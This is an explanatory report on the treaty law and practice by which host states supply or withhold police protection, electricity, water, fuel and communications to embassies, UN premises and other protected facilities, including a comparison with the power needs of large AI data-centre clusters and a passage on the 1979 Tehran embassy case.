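# How protected international facilities depend on the host state for police, power, water and communications

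## What a protected facility gets from its host

On 1 December 2007, Eritrea's government stopped all diesel deliveries to a UN peacekeeping mission monitoring its disputed border with Ethiopia, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 February 2008 from the Secretary-General* (2008). The mission pulled out of Eritrea, and the UN Security Council ended its mandate in July 2008 with *Resolution 1827 (2008)*.

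Local police need permission to enter the premises of international organisations, embassies and some jointly owned laboratories. In most other respects these are ordinary buildings that take electricity from the local grid and water from the local mains, and their staff call the local fire brigade if there is a fire.

An international organisation is a body that states create together. The International Law Commission, a panel of jurists that drafts rules for the UN, defined it in the 2011 *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* as an organisation "established by a treaty or other instrument governed by international law" and having its own legal personality. This means that it is legally separate from the states that created it and can own property, sign contracts and bring claims in its own name. The UN and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva,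 both have legal personality. Neither has territory of its own, so each has to put its buildings on the territory of a state, called the host state. An embassy also sits on a host state's territory, but a single foreign government runs it.

An organisation and its host usually settle their terms in a headquarters agreement, a treaty that sets the legal status of the premises and the host's duties towards them. Peacekeeping missions tend to have a shorter-lived status-of-forces agreement instead. There are also two general treaties. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (the General Convention), whose text is in the UN General Assembly's *Privileges And Immunities of The United Nations* (1946), covers the UN in every state that has joined the convention. The *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) covers embassies.

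Both treaties make the premises inviolable. Under the Vienna Convention, the host's agents may enter an embassy only if the head of the mission consents. They may not search it, take it over for the state's own use or seize it to satisfy a court judgment. The protection covers any premises the mission uses, whoever owns them, including a rented floor in an office block. The General Convention gives the UN's property similar immunity and also bans "any other form of interference".

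These are all things the host must refrain from doing. Inviolability does not make the site foreign territory, and it does not by itself guarantee a water supply. The treaties deal with the host's positive duties, such as police protection, in separate clauses. A host could fully respect the ban on entry and still leave the building without power. The UN might argue that cutting the power is a "form of interference". The host would answer that the immunity covers the UN's property, and that electricity belongs to the utility until it is delivered. The UN has a better argument if border guards block a tanker of diesel it has already bought. Either way, the protection is strongest against people entering the site, which leaves open how much it secures when the host controls the supplies.

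### What crosses the boundary every day

The arrangements differ from country to country, and the times below assume a modern office or laboratory with some backup equipment.

| Supply or service | Who usually controls it | How soon its loss is felt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police outside the fence | Interior ministry or city police | Not at all on a quiet day; within minutes if a hostile crowd arrives |
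| Electricity | National grid operator, then a local distribution company | At once; batteries cover minutes, generators hours or days |
| Water and drainage | Municipal company | Within hours for toilets and kitchens; within hours to a day for water-based cooling |
| Fuel | Private supplier, under the host's import and transport permits | Days to weeks, depending on the tanks |
| Data and telephone links | Telecoms company, under a state licence | Within seconds |
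| Road access | Police and the highways authority | At the next change of shift for staff; within days for deliveries |
| Fire services | City or regional fire brigade | Not at all until there is a fire, then within minutes |

Few of the bodies in the middle column have signed a treaty with anyone. A headquarters agreement binds the state, but companies supply the facility under contract. At UN headquarters in New York, for example, Con Edison (2022), the investor-owned utility that runs Manhattan's steam network, lists the United Nations among the institutions that rely on its steam for heating, cooling and hot water. The United States owes the UN duties under international law, but if Con Edison stopped the steam, the American government would need to use domestic law, such as a regulator's order, to make the company resume supply. A host can also cut off private supplies. In Eritrea, the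 American broadcaster VOA reported at the time, local contractors normally sold the mission its fuel, and the government did not need to own any diesel to stop the supply.

The supplies also depend on one another. The Secretary-General pointed out in his letter that generators were the only source of energy at the mission's remote sites for communications and for keeping food and medicine cold. A diesel shortage therefore threatened the radio and the medical stores as well. In a city, mains water reaches the upper floors of a tall building only while electric pumps run. A backup generator needs more fuel after a few days, and the fuel truck needs an open road. The times in the table are therefore optimistic wherever a host withholds several things at once.

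A facility can try to supply itself, and the UN's founders considered it. In February 1946, before anyone had chosen a site, the UN General Assembly sent its negotiators a draft agreement with the United States for a self-contained UN zone. The draft would have given the UN the right to draw water from beneath its own land and run its own radio stations. The United States would also have had to hand over more land for an airport or a railway station on request. The UN instead built its headquarters on a few blocks of Manhattan, where it relies on the city's services.

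Embassies have even less freedom to set up their own communications. Under the Vienna Convention, the host must permit and protect an embassy's official communications, but the embassy needs the host's consent to install a wireless transmitter, the most obvious alternative to the local telephone company.

### Four ways to withhold

The bluntest way for a host to cut off services is to disconnect them physically. A technician opens a switch at a substation, closes a valve in the street or disables a fibre-optic circuit at the exchange. The effect is immediate, and the facility's own meters record the minute it began. Service can be restored as quickly as it was cut, which makes disconnection useful for threats. The host's best defence is to call it a fault, which may be hard to disprove for a day or two.

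A host can also cut off a facility without touching the cables, by issuing a ministerial order or passing a law that forbids suppliers to sell to it, as Israel did in 2025 against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The companies then disconnect the facility themselves, because a domestic penalty concerns them more than their government's treaty obligations. Such a rule binds every supplier in the country, including potential replacements. It is also a public text that a court can read, so there is little doubt about who decided what. It is harder to reverse than a physical disconnection, because a government that wants to restore supply under a statute may have to go back to its parliament.

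Passive neglect requires no decision, or none that anyone records. The police do not come, or a repair crew never fixes the burst water main outside. The facility has to show more than the lack of service, because a host's duty to protect is generally one of due diligence, which means making reasonable efforts with the means available rather than guaranteeing the result. The dispute therefore depends on what officials knew and what they could have done.

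Electricity shortages make it particularly hard to judge whether a host has neglected a facility. When demand exceeds supply, a grid operator deliberately disconnects some users to keep the rest of the network running, a practice called load shedding. A facility that loses power for two hours on the same rota as its neighbours has suffered a real loss, but it hasn't been singled out. Its complaint is much stronger if the host had promised it essential-agency priority, meaning the same priority as the government's own essential agencies when a service is interrupted.

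The slowest way for a host to put pressure on a facility is through permits, prices or quotas. Officials might trim a monthly fuel allowance, let a tanker driver's pass expire, or leave an application for a larger grid connection unprocessed. Each step has an innocent explanation, which is often true. Price rises are hard for the facility to contest because it has already agreed to pay for its utilities. Under the General Convention, the UN does not claim exemption from taxes that are really charges for public utilities, and embassies likewise pay for specific services. A tariff rise for all large users is therefore difficult to challenge, even when the facility is the only large user in the district. A utility also has an ordinary commercial reason to disconnect a customer with an unpaid bill. A facility that is still growing is the most vulnerable to this kind of pressure, since every extension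 needs another permit.

Hosts can combine these methods. Eritrea stopped fuel deliveries to UNMEE and also withheld permission for the mission to import fuel directly or from the UN's mission in Sudan. UNMEE's closure notice, *UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea is withdrawn*, mentions "crippling restrictions" alongside the fuel problem. Blocking the substitute often matters as much as cutting the original supply, because a facility with a second source can wait out the loss of the first.

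A supply cut-off is the deliberate withholding of electricity, water, fuel or communications. Intent distinguishes it from an accidental outage, and is easiest to prove when the host cuts supplies by law and hardest when it restricts them gradually. A host that wants a facility gone without being seen to break a treaty therefore has good reason to prefer the slower methods.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the size of the demand

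How much a host's control over supplies matters depends on how much the facility needs. Electricity needs are measured as both power and energy. Power is the rate at which electricity is used, measured in watts. A boiling kettle draws about 2,000 watts, so 500 kettles boiling together draw a million watts, or one megawatt (MW). Energy is the total used over time, so it relates to power as distance relates to speed. The 500 kettles would use one megawatt-hour (MWh) if they boiled for an hour.

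A cable has a limit in megawatts, but a battery or a fuel tank also has a limit in megawatt-hours, which determines how long a facility can run after a cut-off. A litre of diesel gives roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity in a good generator, so a road tanker with 30,000 litres carries enough for about 120 MWh. That would run a large office building drawing a steady megawatt for five days.

AI clusters are much further up the scale, at the top. They are data centres, or groups of linked ones, whose chips work together to train or run large AI models. In the table below, the figures for San Diego and the three working clusters come from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The entry for the largest campus comes from Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).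 New York's peak comes from *A Stronger, More Resilient New York*, the City of New York's plan after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The entries for the office and CERN are round numbers that give only the order of magnitude.

| Facility or city | Electric power | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large office building | about 1 MW | Draw in working hours |
| CERN | up to about 200 MW | Draw with the accelerators running |
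| San Diego | about 800 MW | Average draw of the whole city |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | about 824 MW | Capacity for computing equipment, November 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | about 946 MW | Capacity for computing equipment, November 2026 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | about 1,037 MW | Capacity for computing equipment, November 2026 |
| Campus that OpenAI has leased from SB Energy | 10,000 MW | Announced size |
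| New York City | over 11,000 MW | Summer peak |

The rows are not strictly comparable. A city's average is lower than its peak, and the figures for the three working clusters leave out cooling and other overheads, so the whole sites can draw more than the table shows. These differences don't affect the comparison much. At full load, the computers at New Carlisle would use as much electricity in one day as the one-megawatt office uses in nearly three years. The tanker load of fuel that kept the office open until the end of the week would run them for about seven minutes.

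A facility's size affects its relationship with the host as well as its fuel bill. An office building uses little power and shares its cable with the rest of the street. Cutting it off alone usually means sending someone to the premises, and doing so would save almost nothing even in a severe shortage. A promise of priority to an embassy or a UN office is therefore easy for the host to keep. A cluster that draws a thousand megawatts has its own high-voltage connection, and an engineer in a distant control room can disconnect it by opening the breakers. This frees more power than San Diego uses on average. Even a host with no quarrel with the owners would have a strong reason to disconnect the cluster on an evening when power is short, because keeping a promise of priority could mean blacking out a city of its own voters instead.

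Demand on this scale now extends beyond a few sites. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), a report by the data-centre research firm Uptime Intelligence, counts more than 350 projects for campuses above 100 MW made public since early 2021. North America accounts for 80% of the power in the plans developers announced in 2025. If several states wanted to own a cluster jointly, as CERN's members own their laboratory, and built it where the industry is building, their host would most likely be the United States or one of its neighbours.

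According to Uptime Intelligence, developers of the largest campuses plan to run them off the grid with their own power plants, while others plan to combine a grid connection with a smaller amount of on-site generation. The grid operator can't cut off power to a campus that generates all its own. But if the plant burns gas, the fuel normally arrives by pipeline from outside the site, and the host can shut off the pipeline.

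## 1946–1961: the treaty duties to protect and supply

The diplomats who wrote promises of electricity and water into treaties in the 1940s were planning for office buildings, and they started from a very general rule. Article 105 of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, entitles the UN in every member state to "such privileges and immunities as are necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". A UN lawyer could argue that deliberately cutting off power or water breaks article 105, because the UN can't fulfil its purposes without them. However, a privilege or an immunity normally frees its holder from something, such as a tax or a lawsuit, and article 105 does not oblige anyone to generate or deliver electricity.

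The General Convention of 1946 requires a host to treat the UN's official communications at least as well as those of any foreign government, including its embassy, in the priorities, rates and taxes for mail, telegrams and telephone calls. A host that gives embassies priority on a congested line must therefore give the UN at least the same priority. The duty is only comparative, so shutting down the whole network would treat the UN no worse than anyone else.

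The convention covers payment for water and electricity but does not require anyone to supply them. The UN is exempt from direct taxes but pays for utilities, and its lawyers have had to distinguish taxes from utility charges. A collection of UN legal opinions describes a draft lease that would have made the UN Development Programme pay for waste removal. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that a charge based on the property's value was a tax, which the UN need not pay, but a charge for the service actually provided was not. It regarded water and electricity as the standard examples of utility services.

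The Headquarters Agreement, which the UN and the United States signed on 26 June 1947, contains a promise of supply. The UN reported that year that American negotiators had also agreed to widen its telecommunications privileges. Section 4 of the agreement lets the UN run its own short-wave radio stations, so it depends less on the local telephone company than an embassy does.

### Police at the boundary

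Section 16 of the agreement requires the American authorities to exercise due diligence to ensure that neither intruding groups nor disturbances in the immediate vicinity upset the "tranquility" of the headquarters district. They must also post whatever police this requires on its boundaries. Inside the district, they provide police to keep order or remove people only if the Secretary-General asks. The Secretary-General could therefore keep the New York police out of the building, and they would still have to guard the street.

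Police powers to protect a facility depend partly on local law. The UN Secretariat's *The Practice of the United Nations, the Specialized Agencies* (1967) describes a New York case in which police asked pickets outside the UN's main entrance to move to the other side of First Avenue and arrested those who refused. In 1956 a magistrate convicted them of disorderly conduct, citing the Headquarters Agreement. New York's highest court reversed the convictions the next year because this kind of picketing was not disorderly conduct under the state's penal law, and it held that the case did not depend on the agreement. The UN's Legal Counsel thought the agreement gave the police ample authority to ban demonstrations at the edge of the district. A host can therefore send officers promptly, as the treaty requires, but the officers may lack the legal power to clear the pavement. The Tehran case of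 1979–1980 dealt with how much a host must do when a crowd breaks in.

### What section 17 promises

Section 17 requires the American authorities to use "the powers which they possess" over public services, "to the extent requested by the Secretary-General", to ensure that the district gets the services it needs on equitable terms. These include electricity, water, gas, post, telephone, transport, drainage, refuse collection, fire protection and snow removal. If a service stops or is at risk of stopping, the authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to the similar needs of essential American government agencies, and act accordingly so that the UN's work does not suffer.

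Because the clause refers to existing powers, it obliges American authorities to use the authority they have but does not guarantee electricity. "American authorities" includes the state and the city as well as the federal government, and their powers differ by service. New York City runs the water mains and the fire department, so it can provide both services itself. Con Edison owns the power cables, and the state's Public Service Commission can only regulate the company. The UN therefore has a firmer claim to water than to electricity, although the same sentence covers both.

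The authorities don't have to act until the Secretary-General asks. This protects the UN from officials who might use a fault as an excuse to take over its supply, but it also gives a reluctant host a reason to wait. Someone at headquarters therefore has to know whom to call at any hour, and should keep a record of the call.

"Equitable terms" means a fair price and fair conditions, without a figure for either. It also implies that the UN will pay.

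Section 17 ranks the UN equally only with essential agencies of the federal government, and the agreement does not define an essential agency. Hospitals, the subway and the city's water pumps are mostly not federal agencies, so the UN can't use section 17 to claim a place ahead of them. Equal treatment also doesn't entitle the UN to better service than the essential agencies themselves get.

Suppose the power fails across Manhattan one evening, and engineers restore it one neighbourhood at a time. Once the Secretary-General asks for help, officials must give the UN's security control room the same priority as a similar room in a federal building. The lighting in the UN's conference halls would get the same priority as ordinary office lighting. The UN would have good grounds to complain if officials sent a mobile generator to the federal building and nothing to the UN while a second generator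 stood idle, but not if a damaged cable kept both buildings dark until morning.

Section 17 does not oblige the federal government to obtain new powers, even if its existing ones could not stop a strike at Con Edison. The Taft–Hartley Act, which Congress passed over President Truman's veto three days before the Headquarters Agreement was signed, lets the president ask a court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days. The strike must affect all or a substantial part of an industry and imperil national health or safety. A strike that interrupted heating on the east side of Manhattan would probably not qualify, so the federal government would lack the power to stop it. State officials could still mediate, and the regulator could press the company to keep its plants staffed. If those efforts failed, the United States would still have met its obligation under section 17.

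A federal order for Con Edison to disconnect the UN would be different, because the government would be using its powers for the opposite of the purpose the treaty sets. American lawyers would have two arguments. The first is that when Congress approved the agreement in 1947, it added that nothing in the agreement weakened the right of the United States to safeguard its own security. The second would require Congress to forbid supply by statute, after which officials could claim that they no longer had any power to help. The UN would reply that a state can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, which is a good argument under international law. But American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty if Congress clearly intended the conflict, so the UN could still be without electricity even if the United States had broken the treaty.

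### Price caps and firmer wording

Later negotiators kept the structure of section 17 and tightened parts of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, made its agreement with Austria a decade later and published it in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). The Netherlands went further in 2007 in its treaty for the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a criminal court set up after the murder of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafic Hariri. The treaty is on the Dutch government's legal portal, Overheid.nl, as *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the United Nations* (2007).

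| Point | UN–United States, 1947 | IAEA–Austria, in force 1958 | Lebanon tribunal–Netherlands, 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic duty | Use existing powers to ensure supply | Use existing powers to ensure supply | "Secure" the services |
| Price cap | None | Lowest comparable rate for Austrian government administrations | Lowest comparable rate for the host's essential agencies and organs |
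| During an interruption | Needs equal in importance to similar needs of essential agencies | Needs equal in importance to those of essential agencies | The priority that essential agencies and organs receive |
| Police outside | Due diligence | Due diligence | "All effective and adequate measures" |

The Dutch duty to "secure" services is not limited to what officials already have the power to do. If a private electricity company refused to supply the tribunal, the Dutch government could not excuse itself by saying it had no authority over the company. It would have to obtain the supply, by passing a regulation or buying the electricity itself. The duty still depends on a request, and "secure" does not expressly guarantee that storms or broken cables will never interrupt service.

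The wording on priority also differs. American officials must consider the UN's needs as important as those of essential agencies, which leaves room for disagreement about how urgent those needs are. The Dutch agreement gives the tribunal the same priority as essential agencies. If the Netherlands keeps a list of such users for emergencies, the tribunal can ask in advance whether it is included. This priority is much harder to honour for a customer that draws hundreds of megawatts.

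The price caps apply only where public authorities supply the service or control its price. Where private retailers compete, the authorities may control the network charge but not the price of electricity, so the cap would cover only part of the bill. The caps also depend on a comparable rate. A tribunal can use a ministry's rate, but a facility that uses more electricity than all the ministries combined would have trouble finding one.

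The treaties cover fuel less fully than electricity. Austria promised the IAEA allotments of petrol and other fuels, but only for the agency's official cars. To fuel diesel generators, an organisation would need to rely on its right to import articles for official use without restrictions, and on the host letting the trucks through.

These clauses also place duties on the organisation. Both the IAEA and the Lebanon tribunal agreed to let utility workers in to inspect and repair pipes and cables, provided this did not unreasonably disturb the work of the IAEA or the tribunal. An organisation that delayed a repair crew for security clearance would have a weak complaint about the outage. If there is a fire, the tribunal's agreement with the Netherlands presumes consent to enter when officials can't reach the registrar or the registrar's delegate in time.

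### Embassies have no public-services clause

Article 22 of the Vienna Convention of 1961 bans entry to a mission's premises without consent. It also gives the host state a special duty to protect the premises against intrusion and damage and to prevent any disturbance of the mission's peace. Article 25 requires the host to give the mission "full facilities for the performance of the functions of the mission", but the convention contains no list of utilities. Article 27 requires the host to permit and protect free communication for official purposes.

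Article 25 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is the most likely source of a duty to supply, but the drafters left it vague. In its 1958 commentary on the draft, the International Law Commission wrote that the host should make every effort to help, and assumed that missions would keep their requests within reasonable limits. An embassy in a capital with daily power cuts can't demand an uninterrupted supply on that basis. An embassy has a much stronger claim under article 25 if it is the only building on its street without power.

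### Which duty does a supply cut-off break?

A government that objects to a cut-off would prefer to call it a breach of inviolability. *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic Premises* (2025), a chapter of the Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of American foreign relations law, supports a broad reading. Its comment on diplomats and their residences is that the host may not interfere with an inviolable person, place or object "in any way" without consent. Switching off the heating in winter is interference in the ordinary sense. *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Countermeasures* (1986) notes that the drafters of the Vienna Convention also stated inviolability in absolute terms and made no exception for embassies that abuse it. The rule would lose much of its purpose if officials who were forbidden to enter a mission could drive its staff out by cutting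 off the heating.

The argument for reading article 22 narrowly starts from its text, which covers entry, search, seizure and protection from harm. A host state can cut off the electricity without entering the premises. The negotiators of headquarters agreements also wrote separate clauses on utilities, which would have been largely unnecessary if inviolability already guaranteed supply.

The UN Secretariat took a middle position in a 1967 study. It said host authorities must also let the UN work without improper interference that has an effect inside the premises, even if it is not an immediate violation of them. A power cut fits that description well. But the study presents this obligation as wider than inviolability "per se" and less absolute than the ban on officials entering. It therefore gives more support to the claim that a cut-off is wrongful than to the claim that it breaches inviolability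 itself.

State practice doesn't settle the question either. In June 1998 President Alyaksandr Lukashenka of Belarus evicted 22 foreign envoys from their residences near Minsk, citing repairs to the sewer and water lines. When they protested, he turned off the electricity, gas and water, The Independent reported, and a new ditch kept their cars out. An ambassador's residence has the same protection as the embassy. The European Union objected "in the strongest terms" to the loss of water, electricity and telephones, according to European Voice (1998). Belarus denied violating the Vienna Convention, RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported. Western governments withdrew their ambassadors and suspended aid, which they could do without proving which article Belarus had broken. Because the eviction was also a serious grievance, the protests are poor evidence of what governments think about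 a cut-off alone.

Iraq's occupation of Kuwait gives a slightly clearer comparison. Iraq claimed to have annexed the country and ordered the embassies there to close. In August 1990 it cut off power to the British, French, Italian and Austrian missions, and both power and water to the American, East German and Norwegian ones, as Deseret News reported in *Iraq cuts supplies to embassies*. In September Iraqi forces broke into diplomatic premises, and France told the UN Security Council that the forcible entry violated the Vienna Conventions. In Resolution 674, adopted in October, the Council demanded access to food, water and basic services for people in Kuwait, including embassy staff. It based that demand on their protection and well-being, and did not call the loss of services a breach of inviolability. The Council also demanded utilities for an embassy in 2009, during a crisis in Honduras.

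The duty to give facilities is easier to apply to a deliberate cut-off, because a host that disconnects one embassy has plainly failed to make every effort to help it work. The host can reply that "facilities" means help with permits, housing and access to officials, and that electricity is a commercial matter between the embassy and its supplier. This reply is weaker if the host ordered the supplier to stop. The case is clearer still for telephone and data lines, because article 27 directly protects an embassy's freedom to communicate, and a government that disables the embassy's only working line can hardly claim to be protecting that freedom.

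If an organisation has a public-services clause, it is usually the best basis for a claim. The clause covers electricity and water by name, so the organisation doesn't need to stretch a rule about entry to its premises. But its qualifications weaken it, such as the one limiting the host's duty to the powers it already has. The host will use them whenever it can describe the cut-off as a company's decision or a technical fault.

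An organisation can still invoke good faith if no more specific obligation applies. In 1980 the International Court of Justice considered a proposal by other Arab states to move a regional office of the World Health Organization out of Alexandria after Egypt had made peace with Israel. Egypt, as host, opposed the move. The Court advised that Egypt and the organisation had to consult each other in good faith, and that whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice. UNRWA's general counsel had accepted in 1968 that UN bodies operate on a state's territory only with its consent, and that the host may decide that their work must end. Together these opinions suggest that a host which wants an organisation to leave should say so and negotiate a departure, instead of making the building uninhabitable. However, the Court has also held that good faith does not create an obligation where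 none would otherwise exist, so the principle can prevent a host from abusing a treaty right but can't require it to supply electricity under a treaty that covers only immunity.

If a host government orders services to protected premises cut off, it almost certainly breaches any public-services clause that applies and, if the premises are an embassy, its duty to provide facilities for the mission's work. It is harder to argue that the cutoff also breaches inviolability, unless the host combines it with a blockade or uses it to force people out.

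### Why the label matters for countermeasures

The distinction between countermeasures and retorsion determines whether a host can justify a cut-off as a response to someone else's wrongdoing. A countermeasure would normally break an obligation, but a state may take it temporarily to make another state stop a breach or repair it. Retorsion, such as ending a voluntary aid programme, is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission explains this distinction and the rules on countermeasures in *Countermeasures*, a chapter of the commentary on its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

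Suppose a foreign government unlawfully freezes the bank account of the host's embassy in its capital, and the host responds by cutting the power to that government's embassy. If the host had no duty to provide electricity, the cut-off is retorsion and would be lawful even without provocation. If the cut-off breaches article 25, it might still be lawful as a countermeasure, but the host would first have to demand the account's release and offer to negotiate, and its response would have to be proportionate. If the cut-off breaches inviolability, no earlier wrong can excuse it, because article 50 of the Commission's articles requires states to respect the inviolability of diplomatic premises even when taking countermeasures.

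The commentary makes the middle result plausible. It accepts that measures affecting diplomatic privileges may be lawful countermeasures if they do not prejudice inviolability. Its examples of the protected core are articles 22, 24, 29, 44 and 45 of the Vienna Convention, but not article 25 or 27. The list is illustrative, so the omission is only a hint. A host state would also argue that countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and that power is easy to restore. That argument fails once the outage has ruined medicines or endangered someone's health, since countermeasures may not affect fundamental human rights.

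Embassies are also subject to reciprocity. Under article 47 of the Vienna Convention, a host may apply the convention restrictively to an embassy if that embassy's government does the same to the host's own mission. The United States can do this through the Foreign Missions Act of 1982, which includes utilities among the benefits on which the Secretary of State may impose conditions. A restrictive application is not a breach, but the two can be difficult to tell apart when a phrase is as loose as "full facilities".

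An international organisation has better protection, at least in law. A host in a dispute with one member state can't harm the organisation as a countermeasure against that state, because the host owes separate duties to the organisation. If a host shut down a laboratory to punish one of the states that paid for it, the laboratory and its other members would still have a valid complaint.

The Commission's 2011 articles, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2012), apply if the organisation itself has done wrong. The host must respect any inviolability of the organisation's premises and, as far as possible, choose countermeasures that limit the effect on its functions. A host that is also a member must check that the organisation's rules allow the countermeasure and that it has no other appropriate means of getting compliance. A total power cut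 would be hard to justify under these conditions because its main effect is to stop the organisation's work. Reducing supply but leaving essential systems running would be easier to defend. But the Assembly only took note of the articles and left open whether to turn them into a treaty, so a host can dispute whether every condition binds it.

### Unpaid bills

A utility's case for disconnecting a facility is strongest when the facility hasn't paid. The utility can sue an ordinary customer over an unpaid electricity bill and may eventually seize money from the customer's bank account. The UN is immune from such proceedings unless it waives its immunity, and even then the waiver does not extend to execution, the forced collection of a judgment. The UN Secretariat interprets execution to include garnishee orders, by which a court orders a bank to pay a creditor directly. The UN decides for itself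 how to comply with a judgment.

The UN's contracts are still binding. The UN Secretariat describes a standard clause that sends disputes with suppliers to commercial arbitration if negotiation fails. A utility could win an award this way, but it couldn't send bailiffs to collect. Creditors of embassies face a similar problem. In 1993 a federal appeals court in New York held that the premises of Zaire's mission to the UN were inviolable, so its landlord could not evict it for unpaid rent. The landlord could obtain a judgment for the money but could not enforce it against the premises.

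Disconnection avoids these obstacles because the company can stop supplying electricity without entering the building or taking anything from it. A private supplier that disconnects a debtor under its normal contract terms has not carried out a "measure of execution", and the host has not ordered the disconnection. A promise of supply on "equitable terms" also does not oblige the host to provide free electricity. If the organisation's supply were protected as well as its property, the company would have no effective remedy.

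If a court orders the disconnection to enforce a judgment, or a minister asks the company to collect an old debt in the middle of a political dispute, the organisation could argue that the state is using the bill to get around its immunity. Selective treatment would be good evidence, for example if the company normally gave public bodies six months to pay but gave the organisation a week. The dispute may also be about the size of the bill. If a host raises the tariff for one customer and the company then disconnects it for refusing to pay, the price caps in the Austrian and Dutch agreements give the customer a defence that the UN lacks in New York.

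An organisation can avoid most of this by paying the undisputed part at once and the rest under protest, then going to arbitration. The host can also pay the supplier in the meantime and claim the money from the organisation later. Neither step helps much if the organisation has run out of money because its members haven't paid their contributions. A host that hasn't paid its own contributions has helped to create the debt over which its utility is threatening disconnection.

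### Arbitration under section 21

An embassy in Washington that loses its supply has no automatic right to take the United States to court. A separate protocol to the Vienna Convention gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over states that accept it, but the United States withdrew in October 2018, after Palestine had used the protocol to sue it. For the UN, section 21 of the Headquarters Agreement sends disputes that negotiation does not settle to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses. Either side may also ask the General Assembly to request the Court's advisory opinion on a legal question, and both must follow any interim decision by the arbitrators while they wait for the opinion.

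Such a tribunal could decide what "equitable terms" means, or whether a federal order broke section 17, and its ruling would bind the United States. But it could not act on the day of a power cut, because it would not yet exist. Section 21 sets no deadline for naming arbitrators and provides no substitute if the Secretary of State refuses to name one. The Court faced a similar gap in 1950, in a case about the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. It held that the UN Secretary-General's power to choose a panel's third member when the parties disagreed did not apply if one party had never appointed its own member.

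The UN's commercial contracts are better designed to deal with a party that refuses to appoint an arbitrator. The UN Secretariat records that when a company refused to appoint one in a dispute with UNRWA in 1958, the president of the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration court did so under the contract, and UNRWA won. The UN may therefore find it easier to start a case against a fuel supplier than against the host state.

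The most important test of section 21 came in 1988. Congress had passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN, and the United States declined to arbitrate. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice on 2 March whether the United States had to do so, and the Court answered yes on 26 April. The opinion settled only the duty to begin arbitration, and no tribunal ever heard the dispute. In June an American judge ruled that Congress had not clearly overridden the Headquarters Agreement, and the mission stayed open. Eight weeks was fast for an international court, but if an office with five days of diesel had lost its power supply on the day of the Assembly's request, it would have been without electricity for seven weeks when the Court answered.

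The negotiators solved the problem of delay for another kind of dispute. Under section 8, if the UN and the United States disagree about whether an American law conflicts with the UN's regulations for its own district, the UN's regulation applies until the dispute is settled. The agreements for the IAEA and the Lebanon tribunal have the same rule. This works because the organisation can apply its regulations inside its own building without help. None of the three public-services clauses has a similar rule obliging the host to keep the electricity on until the arbitrators decide.

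## 1979–1980: the duty to send police, judged in the Tehran case

The best-known judgment against a host state for withholding protection concerns police. On 4 November 1979, several hundred armed militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and the Iranian police posted outside did nothing to stop them. The United States sued, and in *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980) the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, although it had no proof that Iran had ordered the attack.

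### Ten to fifteen policemen

Iran normally kept 10 to 15 uniformed policemen outside the embassy compound, and stationed nearby was a contingent of Revolutionary Guards, the new regime's own armed force. So few policemen could not hold back thousands of people for long, and the embassy's safety therefore depended on whether the government would send more.

Iran had come to the US embassy's aid in February 1979, during the unrest after the fall of the Shah, the country's monarch. An armed group overran the embassy at about 10.45 one morning and took 70 people prisoner, including the ambassador. Two people associated with the embassy staff died. Around noon a deputy prime minister, Ebrahim Yazdi, arrived with Revolutionary Guards and returned the compound to the Americans. The prime minister later wrote to express regret, offer compensation and say that he had made arrangements to prevent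 another attack.

In October the United States decided to admit the Shah for medical treatment, and its diplomats expected trouble. Bruce Laingen, who ran the embassy as chargé d'affaires in the absence of an ambassador, asked for protection on 21 October. Yazdi, by then foreign minister, promised it and repeated the promise the next day. On 1 November about 5,000 demonstrators marched up and down outside. The chief of police came in person, and his men kept the crowd out. Laingen told Washington that the police had strengthened their detachment and that it was "more than enough for now", according to the *Memorial of the Government of the United States of America* (1980), the country's written argument to the Court.

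Three days later, at about 10.30 in the morning, militants broke in during a demonstration of some 3,000 people. Rocky Sickmann, one of the embassy's Marine guards, told HistoryNet that the Iranian guards "walked away like nothing was happening". For three hours the embassy kept calling the Foreign Ministry for help. Laingen, who was at the ministry that morning, pleaded with officials there, and the Americans also asked Iran's chargé d'affaires in Washington to intervene. No force came in time. The Revolutionary Guards who later arrived had orders to prevent clashes, and their operations commander afterwards said their task was to protect both the hostages and the "students".

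### How inaction became an act of the state

The judges first found that the attack itself was not an act of the Iranian state. The militants held no official position, and the evidence did not show that any state body had told them to seize the embassy. The U.S. Government had argued that Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, incited the attack, and that so many people took part in the planning that the government probably knew. Khomeini had called on students on 1 November to expand their attacks against the United States and Israel. The Court thought this call was too general to authorise invading an embassy, and noted that the militants claimed the plan as their own. Khomeini reportedly telephoned his congratulations on the evening of the attack, but this later approval did not make the attack an act of the state from the start.

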